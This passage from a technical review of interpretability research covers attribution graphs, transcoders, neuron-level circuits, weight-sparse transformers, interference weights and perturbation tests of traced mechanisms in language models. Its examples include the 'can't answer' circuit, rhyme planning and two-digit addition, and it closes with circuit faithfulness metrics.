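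*Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, November 2026) describes a design that replaces every attention and MLP layer of GPT-2. One pair of transcoders learns features for queries and keys, another transcoder handles the values that heads copy, and another replaces the MLP. The query and key transcoders read the same residual stream and use about 10 to 20 active features per token, with more in later layers. They reconstruct each head's queries and keys, and the dot product of a query and a key, divided by 8, gives the attention score. Because so few features are active, each score is a sum over at most a few hundred feature pairs rather than thousands. But the resulting attention patterns are approximations, unlike the frozen patterns in an ordinary attribution graph.

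Researchers can also look for structure in a head's queries and keys without training a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, split the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts and found that attention scores are high when a query and a key align within one of these parts.

A more drastic option is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further so that its heads attend to fewer positions. Across ten pruned graphs, 90% of the attribution came from 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of an effect that had previously involved more than forty. These simpler circuits belong to the retrained model, and the original GPT-2 may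 work differently.

### Features that stay silent

An inactive feature contributes nothing to later nodes, but the output may still depend on that feature being inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off.

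Suppose a "can't answer" feature receives +3 because someone has asked a question and −5 from known-entity features that are active for Michael Jordan. Its total input is −2, so it stays at zero, and the graph omits both the feature and the −5 that kept it off. For an invented person, Michael Batkin, the −5 is missing, so the input is +3, the feature is active, and the model declines to answer. If the known-entity features became active for Michael Batkin by mistake, the model might invent an answer. The graph would then show what promoted that answer but not what disabled the refusal.

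Tens of millions of features are inactive on any prompt, and most are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues found the important ones by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known person and one about an unknown person. They kept the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair, which include any feature that the known name suppresses. A researcher can then add such a feature to the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt and trace its incoming edges, including the negative ones.

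Comparing two prompts has the same limitation as activation patching, because it reveals only what differs between them. It also requires a guess about what to compare, whereas one attraction of attribution graphs is that a researcher can explore them without a hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues suggest instead ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that switch on. That would work in the example above, but not if two features each suppressed the same target strongly enough to keep it off. Ablating either one would leave the other suppressing the target, just as noising one input of an OR gate doesn't change the output when both inputs are on.

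Looking at the weights between features across all prompts doesn't solve the problem either. The raw weights include many connections between features that are never active together, and these have no effect in practice. To filter them out, Ameisen and colleagues scale the weight V from feature i to feature j by how often the two are active together:

adjusted weight = V × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

Here aᵢ and aⱼ are the two activations and E is the average over many texts. If feature i always silences feature j, then on every text at least one of the two activations is zero. The adjusted weight is then zero, so the filter removes the connections that suppress most reliably.

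### How often the graphs are useful

Coverage scores do not measure how often a graph explains anything of interest. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give the best-known estimate in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, where they applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but add that this is hard to quantify precisely.

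The figure is the researchers' own judgement about prompts they chose, not a success rate on a random sample of what people ask language models. Another team with other interests might arrive at a different number. The figure also does not mean that the graphs explain a quarter of the model's computation. Lindsey and colleagues say that even in the successful cases, their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. The estimate predates the method for attributing attention to pairs of features, which helped with some of the prompts that had failed. Kamath and colleagues describe individual cases of this but do not estimate a new rate.

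A failure to find a mechanism can also have more than one explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets, it sometimes activates features for the final word of a line before starting that line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or it may have planned in a way that the CLT's features did not capture.

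## Tracing through neurons and weights instead of learned features

Error nodes exist because a transcoder copies the model's MLPs imperfectly. A trace through the model's own neurons has no error nodes, because the neurons' contributions add up to exactly what each MLP writes, and it doesn't require a second network. But individual neurons often seem to represent several things at once. Other researchers study the weights, either by training models in which most weights are zero or by trying to read the connections between features across all inputs at once.

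### Circuits made of neurons

In many current language models, an MLP neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, passes one through a function that shrinks most negative values to near zero, and multiplies the two. It then scales a fixed vector by the product and adds it to the stream. The product can be positive or negative, so one neuron can push the stream in two opposite directions.

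Part of the case against neurons came from a poor comparison. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared learned features with the entries of the MLP's output vector, each of which mixes contributions from the whole layer. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Ranking neurons with RelP rather than integrated gradients closed the remaining gap with learned features. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons then reproduced subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. But that test used only four sentence templates, so it is weak evidence about neurons in general.

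In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. On each forward pass they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so most of the computation seems to depend on strong activations. There are still many to trace, since 780 of every 10,000 activations remain, whereas a large CLT averages at most a few hundred active features per token.

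Tigges and colleagues then studied what a neuron's activations do, using attribution to trace which upstream neurons drive the neuron and which downstream neurons use its output. This gives a small subcircuit around the neuron, which can differ from one text to another. They clustered the subcircuits and called each cluster a mode, meaning one computational function. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For example, one neuron is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes.

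Modes could make mixed neurons usable in a circuit. When a neuron responds to two unrelated things, a researcher can't tell from its activation alone which one it is responding to. If different upstream neurons drive it in each case, the trace shows which meaning applies on a given prompt.

AI research agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested these descriptions in several ways. In one test, a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as vague as "places in the American West" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random text, though not from passages about Utah.

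Simulating a neuron from its description is harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, used its description to predict its activation at each token, and measured how much of the resulting increase in loss the predicted values could undo. The predictions undid 73% of what the best possible repair could. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair could undo 0.008 of that, the predictions would undo about 0.006. The 73% figure applies only to strong activations. The agents could also use a description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

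### Was superposition a misdiagnosis?

The Goodfire study is a companion to a broader essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, misread the evidence for superposition. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which described a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. He now says that nothing downstream uses that combination of neurons, so there was no hidden car feature there.

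Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of the same image classifier on its architecture and on weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and data the same. He attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows from one meaning into related ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

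Cammarata's evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He counts a neuron's positive and negative directions separately, and estimates that about 90% have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The models, tools and scoring all differ, so the contrast does not show that the original diagnosis was wrong. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and warns that his percentages depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

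The news article *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports another of his reinterpretations, that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both. It also reports objections to the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture.

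A more specific objection concerns the choice of text. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that interpretability is partly meant to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A small rise in average loss gives little reassurance about such behaviour, because weak activations might matter a great deal on a few unusual prompts.

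Research at Anthropic partly supports the Goodfire view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons write to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

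However, Shone and Dunlap also found that corrupting a model's recall of a fact usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons stand for related concepts, so a person can read the circuit, but it may be large and contain redundancy that makes tests of one neuron at a time unreliable.

Neurons also make it easier to compare two versions of a model, because nobody has to train a new dictionary after each change. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons before and after finetuning, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that finetuning had introduced. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

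### Why an earlier comparison favoured learned features

In 2025, Anthropic found that CLT features scored better than neurons on its own metrics, even after it used a threshold to remove the neurons' weak activations. This result and Goodfire's can both be true, because the tests measure different things.

Anthropic's metrics favour units that are easy to label and leave little of an output unexplained. A CLT has an advantage because its training penalises every active feature and one feature can write to many layers. Neurons score lower for whatever the threshold removes. Goodfire instead asked whether the model still predicts text well without the weak activations, and whether each neuron has a short description, which may list several modes. A model's neurons could pass both tests and still produce a much larger graph than a CLT.

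A smaller graph is not always more accurate, as with the CLTs that skipped intermediate steps. Arora and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing both neurons and sparse autoencoder features in the original model, where the two did about equally well. They did not test CLTs, and their task was narrow.

### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the model instead of the units of analysis. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually increasing the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has a few dozen connections instead of thousands, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse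 circuits*. This makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They isolated a circuit for each task as follows:

1. Attach a switch to every node. A node is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream.
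2. When a switch is off, replace the node's activation at every token with its average over the training text.
3. Train the switches to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The model's weights stay fixed.
4. Keep the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.

These circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary dense models with the same overall loss. Ablating only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the nodes were necessary as well as sufficient.

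The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, each edge a single weight. One neuron is active on any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. Unlike an ordinary attribution graph, the circuit explains where the head attends. Its four main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, including those 9 edges, so Gao and colleagues hope that researchers could find such a circuit without choosing a task first.

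A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and compares the average with a threshold. If this account is right, a long list should dilute the signal, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This circuit is harder to separate from the rest of the network. Its six channels have 283 connections, and the simplified account omits parts with another 1,217 connections.

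Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers could not keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also spent about a day explaining each of three circuits by hand, for tasks they chose because the tasks looked simple.

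The method therefore cannot explain a leading model directly. As a partial remedy, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, along with learned maps between their activations, called bridges. Changing the "quote type" channel in the sparse model and sending the change across a bridge made the dense model much more likely to output the other type of quotation mark. A second example worked less well. Bridges are trained approximations, so they bring back some of the doubt that sparse training was meant to remove.

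*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones can be explained individually, far more than in a dense model.

Drori repeated the sparse training and found that the resulting circuits are compact and readable but can be unfaithful to the model's computation (reported in Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). Gao and colleagues accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness and that full confidence would require a stricter one.

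### Connections that hold on every prompt

An attribution graph describes one prompt, but some of the virtual weights behind it are the same on all prompts. If two features are connected only through the residual stream, the virtual weight between them is

w(s → t) = eₜ · dₛ

where dₛ is the vector that the source feature writes and eₜ is the vector that the target feature reads. Routes through attention heads change with the prompt, but only because the attention patterns do. In principle, a researcher could list all these weights once and have a wiring diagram for every input.

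The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than there are features, so the features' vectors cannot all be at right angles. Two random unit vectors in 256 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.06 in magnitude, but among the 16.8 million pairs formed by 4,096 sources and 4,096 targets, more than a dozen should exceed 0.3 by chance. These accidental connections are called interference weights. Training is unlikely to remove one if its two features are never active together, because it then never affects the output. Some interference weights do affect the output, usually for the worse.

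Anthropic's adjusted weight scales each virtual weight by how often the two features it connects are active together, which filters out many virtual weights. A weight of 0.8 between features that are never active together becomes zero, while a weight of 0.2 becomes 0.6 if the source feature's average activation, weighted by the target feature's activation, is 3.

Turner and colleagues tested how much of a model's wiring is interference. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, replaced its MLP with 4,096 transcoder features, and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights among its tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored every weight for effectiveness, an estimate of how much removing it would change the output probabilities. For samples of the weights, they also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed the weight. For a weight w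 that feeds a logit directly,

effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the source's activation, p is the probability of the target token, and E is the average over the training text. If s is always 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0008, while a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.42. The smaller weight is about 500 times as effective, because it affects a token that the model might actually choose.

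The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E", but the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects a token directly to an output, so it cannot be an artefact of the transcoder. It is therefore good evidence that a trained model's connections interfere, even if its neurons are as clean as Cammarata believes.

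Large weights are sometimes informative. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these were helpful. A feature active on line breaks had its largest positive weights from token positions, but an opposing input through attention almost cancelled them. Its most effective weights were negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which keep the feature from firing on those tokens. For connections into features, the effectiveness score recomputes whether the target would activate without the weight, so it can detect suppression that a co-activation filter misses.

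Turner and colleagues then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 |

The original loss was about 3.4, so most of the virtual weights can be removed with little effect on the loss. But even the smallest of these networks has about 17 times as many weights as the original model has parameters. Cutting the number of weights to about 2.9 million, the original model's parameter count, made the predictions much worse.

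A better score is unlikely to solve this. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though many had tiny effects. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of the weights would retain 90% of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6% would retain 99%. Measuring helpfulness for every weight takes a lot of computation even in a model this small, and removing many weights together may have effects that the individual scores don't predict. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is to use different units, such as groups of tokens by language or part of speech, so that fewer connections would matter.

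## Testing a traced mechanism by perturbing the model

Tracing produces claims of the form "A drives B, and B raises this output". To test one, researchers use the graph to predict how B and the output should change when A is suppressed or amplified, then make that change in the original model and compare the result with the prediction. A replacement model is called mechanistically faithful if it responds to such changes the way the original does.

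Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku in this way on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". If the graph is right, suppressing the features at the start of one path should weaken the rest of that path and "say Austin" but leave the other path unchanged. Suppressing "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" lowered "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas".

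The researchers then suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features, which they had found with a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". The researchers had fixed the features' labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not have regrouped features to fit the results.

### Constrained patching

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so it is difficult to remove without side effects. Suppose a feature writes 2 to layer 2 and 3 to layer 3, and in the original model layer 3 produces its 3 only because it reads the 2. Removing the 2 already makes the 3 disappear, so if the researcher also subtracts the feature's 3 at layer 3, the result is −3 instead of 0.

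Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its feature activations, MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a range of layers and a new activation for the feature, such as the negative of its recorded value.
3. Work out how the new activation changes what the feature writes to each MLP output in the range, and fix those outputs at the changed values.
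4. Let the layers after the range recompute, with attention patterns still at their recorded values, and measure the later features and the output.

An alternative, iterative patching, also recomputes the features inside the range. It captures more of the knock-on effects, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the features.

The choice of layers can determine the result in advance. If the range ends at the layer where B reads from the residual stream, B must change exactly as the graph predicts, because the test repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Effects further downstream are more informative. If A excites B, B excites C, and C raises a token's logit, the change in B is almost guaranteed, but C and the logit could change in ways the graph does not predict. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

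A range that ends too late hides real effects. In the "DAG" example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through other features in layer 13 and beyond. If the range includes those layers, the MLP outputs there are fixed and cannot respond to the perturbation. Ameisen and colleagues tried several end layers for each group and reported the one that lowered the logit most. This is a sensible way to find where a feature acts, but it also makes the graph as likely as possible to pass the test.

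The result of a test also depends on the strength of the perturbation. Setting features to zero often didn't change the model's prediction, so the researchers usually set them to negative values. Setting the single feature that promotes an A in the second place to −1 times its original activation had little effect on the prediction "DAG", but setting it to −5 times had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that a perturbation captures only part of a mechanism even when the graph is right. This is plausible because some of the mechanism may lie in the error nodes. But a test is hard to fail if the researcher can keep increasing the strength until the output changes, and a strong perturbation may put the network in a state that ordinary text never produces.

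Freezing attention makes the test match the graph, but it also means that neither will show whether suppressing a feature would normally redirect an attention head. Freezing also prevents one form of self-repair, in which heads shift their attention to compensate for the damage.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. In the graph, the model computes the last digit and the approximate size of the sum on separate paths. On the ones-digit path, features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that pair of digits, which promotes sums ending in 5. On the magnitude path, which the graph splits into a coarser and a finer version, features such as "about 30" and "about 59" lead to "sum is about 92". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

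The feature for the pair of digits is a necessary step. A feature's input from two numbers a and b is a sum of separate contributions, h(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + c, so

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

If a feature computed directly from the two numbers is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are 4 and 6. So no such feature can detect "the sum is 5". The model first needs features for particular combinations of numbers, which Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features.

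The graph was tested by setting each group of features to the negative of its original value. Suppressing either ones-digit feature suppressed the whole ones-digit path but left the magnitude path mostly intact. Suppressing the "about 30" or "about 59" feature did the reverse. These results support the claim that the paths are separate.

The exact answers fit less well. With "ends in 6" suppressed, the model confidently output 98. One possible explanation is that only the 9 was left, so the model added 9 to itself, got a last digit of 8, and kept the 9 in the tens place from the magnitude path. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should leave 6 + 6, which gives a last digit of 2 and an answer of 92, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such arithmetic. The graph predicted that the last digit would change and that the answer would stay in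 roughly the right range, whereas the explanation about adding 9 to itself was devised after seeing the result.

Suppressing features later in the circuit led to less precise but still sensible errors. The model's probability spread over a range of about five numbers without the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9, and over a wider range without the feature for sums ending in 95.

### How well graphs predict effects in general

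Individual examples can be unrepresentative, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on the activations of downstream features. The Spearman correlation between a feature's influence on another in the graph and its measured effect averaged 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. The correlation compares only rankings, so it does not test whether the graph gets the size of the effects right. It also does not test their direction, because the researchers compared absolute values.

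A stricter test compares the whole internal state. The researchers made the same perturbation in the original model and the local replacement model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects at each later layer. One layer later, the changes in the two models had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles, and an average normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two changes of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a normalised squared error of 2 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, so these averages are what we would expect if the replacement model got the size of the change about right and its direction somewhat wrong.

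The discrepancies between the local replacement model and the original model compound over later layers. The direction of the change drifts gradually, but its size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model holds normalisation fixed, while the original rescales its residual stream after a perturbation. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest versions their errors then grew slightly faster.

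Larger CLTs were no more faithful on this test, and slightly less faithful by some measures, even though they reconstruct activations better and leave less influence to error nodes. A high completeness score therefore doesn't guarantee that a graph will predict the effects of a perturbation.

These results look worse than those of the case studies, where most perturbations worked as expected, partly because the case studies used less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually perturb several features at once, check only the direction of the effects, and use the layer with the largest effect. In principle, a graph should predict how changing any feature at any layer affects any other feature, but the methods are still far from doing this for features many layers downstream.

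### Tests with free attention and control groups

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B without freezing attention. They used a program to group and label the features of each graph. They then suppressed the groups for one answer, such as those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified the corresponding groups for another. They counted a swap as successful if the model's continuation contained the first token of the new answer. As a control, they repeated the swaps with random features, matched in number and distribution across layers.

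| Question | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control on state capitals changed the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, and succeeded only 4.2% of the time. Grouping features by concept therefore mattered much more than changing influential ones.

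The success rates are still best-case figures. For each pair, Birardi and Paulo counted only the best of seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups, or their equivalents. If the default strength failed, they searched for one that worked. Perturbing all three groups was the best choice for only 15% of the pairs of states. But they also searched over strengths for the controls, so that search alone cannot explain the gap.

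*DifFRACT* tested graphs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], also without freezing attention. For each of 86 graphs, the researchers took the 30 features that most influenced other features, ablated them one at a time in the original model, and measured the effect on each of the other 29. The average Spearman correlation with the graph's predictions was 0.68 for graphs that explain a feature of the image and 0.55 for those that explain a feature of the text prompt. For graphs of image features in two other generators, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. These figures are close to the 0.72 for language models, although the tests differ in detail.

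The text graphs leave less unexplained than the image graphs but have a lower correlation. Features account for 84% of the target's input in the text graphs but only 46% in the image graphs, where error nodes account for another 30%. This is further evidence that higher coverage does not necessarily mean higher faithfulness.

In one experiment, the prompt mentioned a dog, and the graph contained a feature that suppresses cat features. Other features carry the information about the dog, so the graph implies that inverting the suppressor alone should not produce a cat. Inverting it alone produced no cats in 36 images, and suppressing the dog features alone produced a cat once. Doing both produced a cat in 36.1% of images, even though the researchers pushed each set of features less strongly than when they changed it alone. The comparison is not clean because the strengths differed, but the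 annotators did not know which intervention had produced each image.

Researchers can also apply the method to a behaviour whose mechanism they already know, as Goodfire did in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*. One such behaviour is the later-year task in GPT-2 small. Earlier hand tracing found that the model's last MLPs raise the probability of years after the starting one. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues report that Goodfire used CLT graphs to study this "greater than" mechanism, and that several groups have reproduced many of Anthropic's findings, though with some uninterpretable components and missing steps. Agreement with earlier work is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on the replacement model, but the earlier account may be incomplete.

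### Other explanations for a successful perturbation

Suppose a graph contains the chain A → B → C → output, and suppressing A lowers the output. This is evidence that A affects the output, but the effect might bypass B and C. To test B's role, a researcher can suppress A while holding B at its original value. If the effect runs through B, the output should recover. If the output stays low, A acts by another route.

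Steering can also succeed without tracing. Image generators often draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. *DifFRACT* corrected such errors by suppressing a feature for red along with three others chosen from its traced graph, and got the requested colour in 82.1% of images. Choosing the three by how often they were active together with the red feature instead worked in 76.7% of images, a difference that was not statistically significant. The graph's choices destroyed the object in fewer images (13.8% compared with 21.7%). The graph therefore made the edits more precise, but the success rate alone is little evidence that its paths were right.

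A feature's label also doesn't show whether the feature matters on a particular prompt. In preliminary work from May 2026, Anthropic found two features that were both active when a model was asked the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. The effects differed because the two features fed into different features. The second fed into features for colour codes in programming, and suppressing it did change the answer when the question was about the hex code for green.

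The researchers tested whether this information helps to predict which features matter. They collected ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer when suppressed. A score of 0 means always ranking the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5. The model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most. Showing it the downstream features as well improved the score to 0.381, and adding the words that each feature promotes improved it to 0.355. Even with all of this, predicting which feature would change the answer remained difficult.

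A perturbation can also support a description that is true only at one level of detail. Kantamneni and Tegmark found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry. The addition graphs show lookup-table features instead. In the joint review, Lindsey and colleagues suggest that transcoders can break up geometric structures of this kind because they are trained to preserve information rather than geometry. The two accounts may be compatible, since Ameisen and colleagues think their features carry out coarse and fine versions of the same method. Suppressing a lookup-table feature cannot distinguish the two accounts, because errors in the sum would be expected under either one.

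### Does the model plan its rhymes?

Planning is a good test of how much a perturbation can prove, because a model may represent a future word without preparing for it. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found "rabbit" features active at the line break, before the second line began. They suppressed these and a competing group of "habit" features, and added a "green" feature from another poem. These edits changed the final word only when made at the line break. Changing the planned word could also change the words leading up to it.

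*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* turns this kind of evidence into two conditions that a claim of planning can fail. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that

1. causes the model to output that word later (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write a context that leads up to the word (backward planning).

Suppose a model continues "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin", and already represents "Austin" at the word "Texas". Removing that representation might stop the model from writing "Austin", which would meet the first condition. But the model would write "is" with or without the representation, so this is not planning in the full sense.

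Hanna and Ameisen first tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a simple case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". Only the largest model did this reliably. Ablating features for the planned word made models worse at choosing "an", and amplifying those features fivefold made them much better on examples they had got wrong. Amplifying random features did not help.

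The planning features for "accountant" might promote "an" directly. To check, the researchers amplified these features again while freezing all the others. The effect was much weaker, and the amplification reduced accuracy as often as it improved it. This supports the graph, which shows the planning features working partly through other features that promote "a" or "an".

For rhymes, the researchers generated 985 opening lines and had the models complete the couplets. Then, at the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and amplified those for a different one. The largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. Their ordinary rhyming accuracy was about 60%.

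The test for backward planning used two versions of the second line, the original and one written under steering, each with its last word removed. The model then finished each line while being steered towards the new rhyme. If it had written the steered line to prepare for that rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce the rhyme from that line than from the original. It was about equally likely to produce the rhyme from either line, so the second condition failed.

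The failure does not rule out planning. The researchers' rule for finding rhyme features missed some of them, and the larger models' results were slightly in the expected direction. In a few couplets, Qwen-3 14B also had features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night". The researchers amplified such features while models continued simple stories. The larger models then sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word, such as "in the night", which would be planning over a few words rather than a whole line.

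## Scoring and proving what a whole circuit explains

Perturbing a feature tests one step of a circuit. To test a whole circuit, researchers keep its parts, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The usual score is faithfulness, which extends the formula for restoring a single head to the whole circuit:

faithfulness = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

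Here m is a measure of behaviour, usually the logit difference. The full model gives m_clean on the clean prompt and m_corrupted on the corrupted one. In the patched run, the circuit processes the clean prompt while everything outside it keeps its activations from the corrupted prompt.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. If the circuit alone gives 2, its faithfulness is 3/4 = 0.75. If it gives 4, the score is 5/4 = 1.25, so the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer, such as the Negative Name Movers. If the circuit gives −2, the score is −1/4 = −0.25, so it favours the wrong answer more strongly than the model does on the corrupted prompt. Seth and colleagues treat negative scores as real reversals of behaviour, not as measurement errors.

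Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, used this score to decide how large a circuit had to be. In their task, a model should continue "The victim was examined by the" with a person and "The victim was blinded by the" with a thing. They added edges in order of importance until faithfulness reached 85%, which took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in three other models. Random circuits of the same size scored 86 to 94 percentage points lower. However, the scores cover only the prompt pairs on which the model made the intended distinction, which were fewer than half of the pairs for every model.

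### Circuit completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues' other two tests can expose problems that faithfulness misses. A circuit is complete if it still behaves like the full model after any set of its components is removed from both. It is minimal if every component affects the circuit's behavior, even if some do so only after other components are removed.

For example, suppose components A and B are the inputs of an OR gate and both are on, while component D has no effect.

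| Circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B and D | Yes | Yes | No |

The first circuit is incomplete because removing A disables the circuit but not the full model, which still has B. In the second, removing either component alone changes nothing, so a minimality test that removed only one component at a time would wrongly classify both as unnecessary. The third is complete but not minimal, because D never matters.

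### Why the score depends on the tester

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller et al., 2024) showed that a circuit's score depends on how researchers run the test. Later work has confirmed this with newer methods and larger models.

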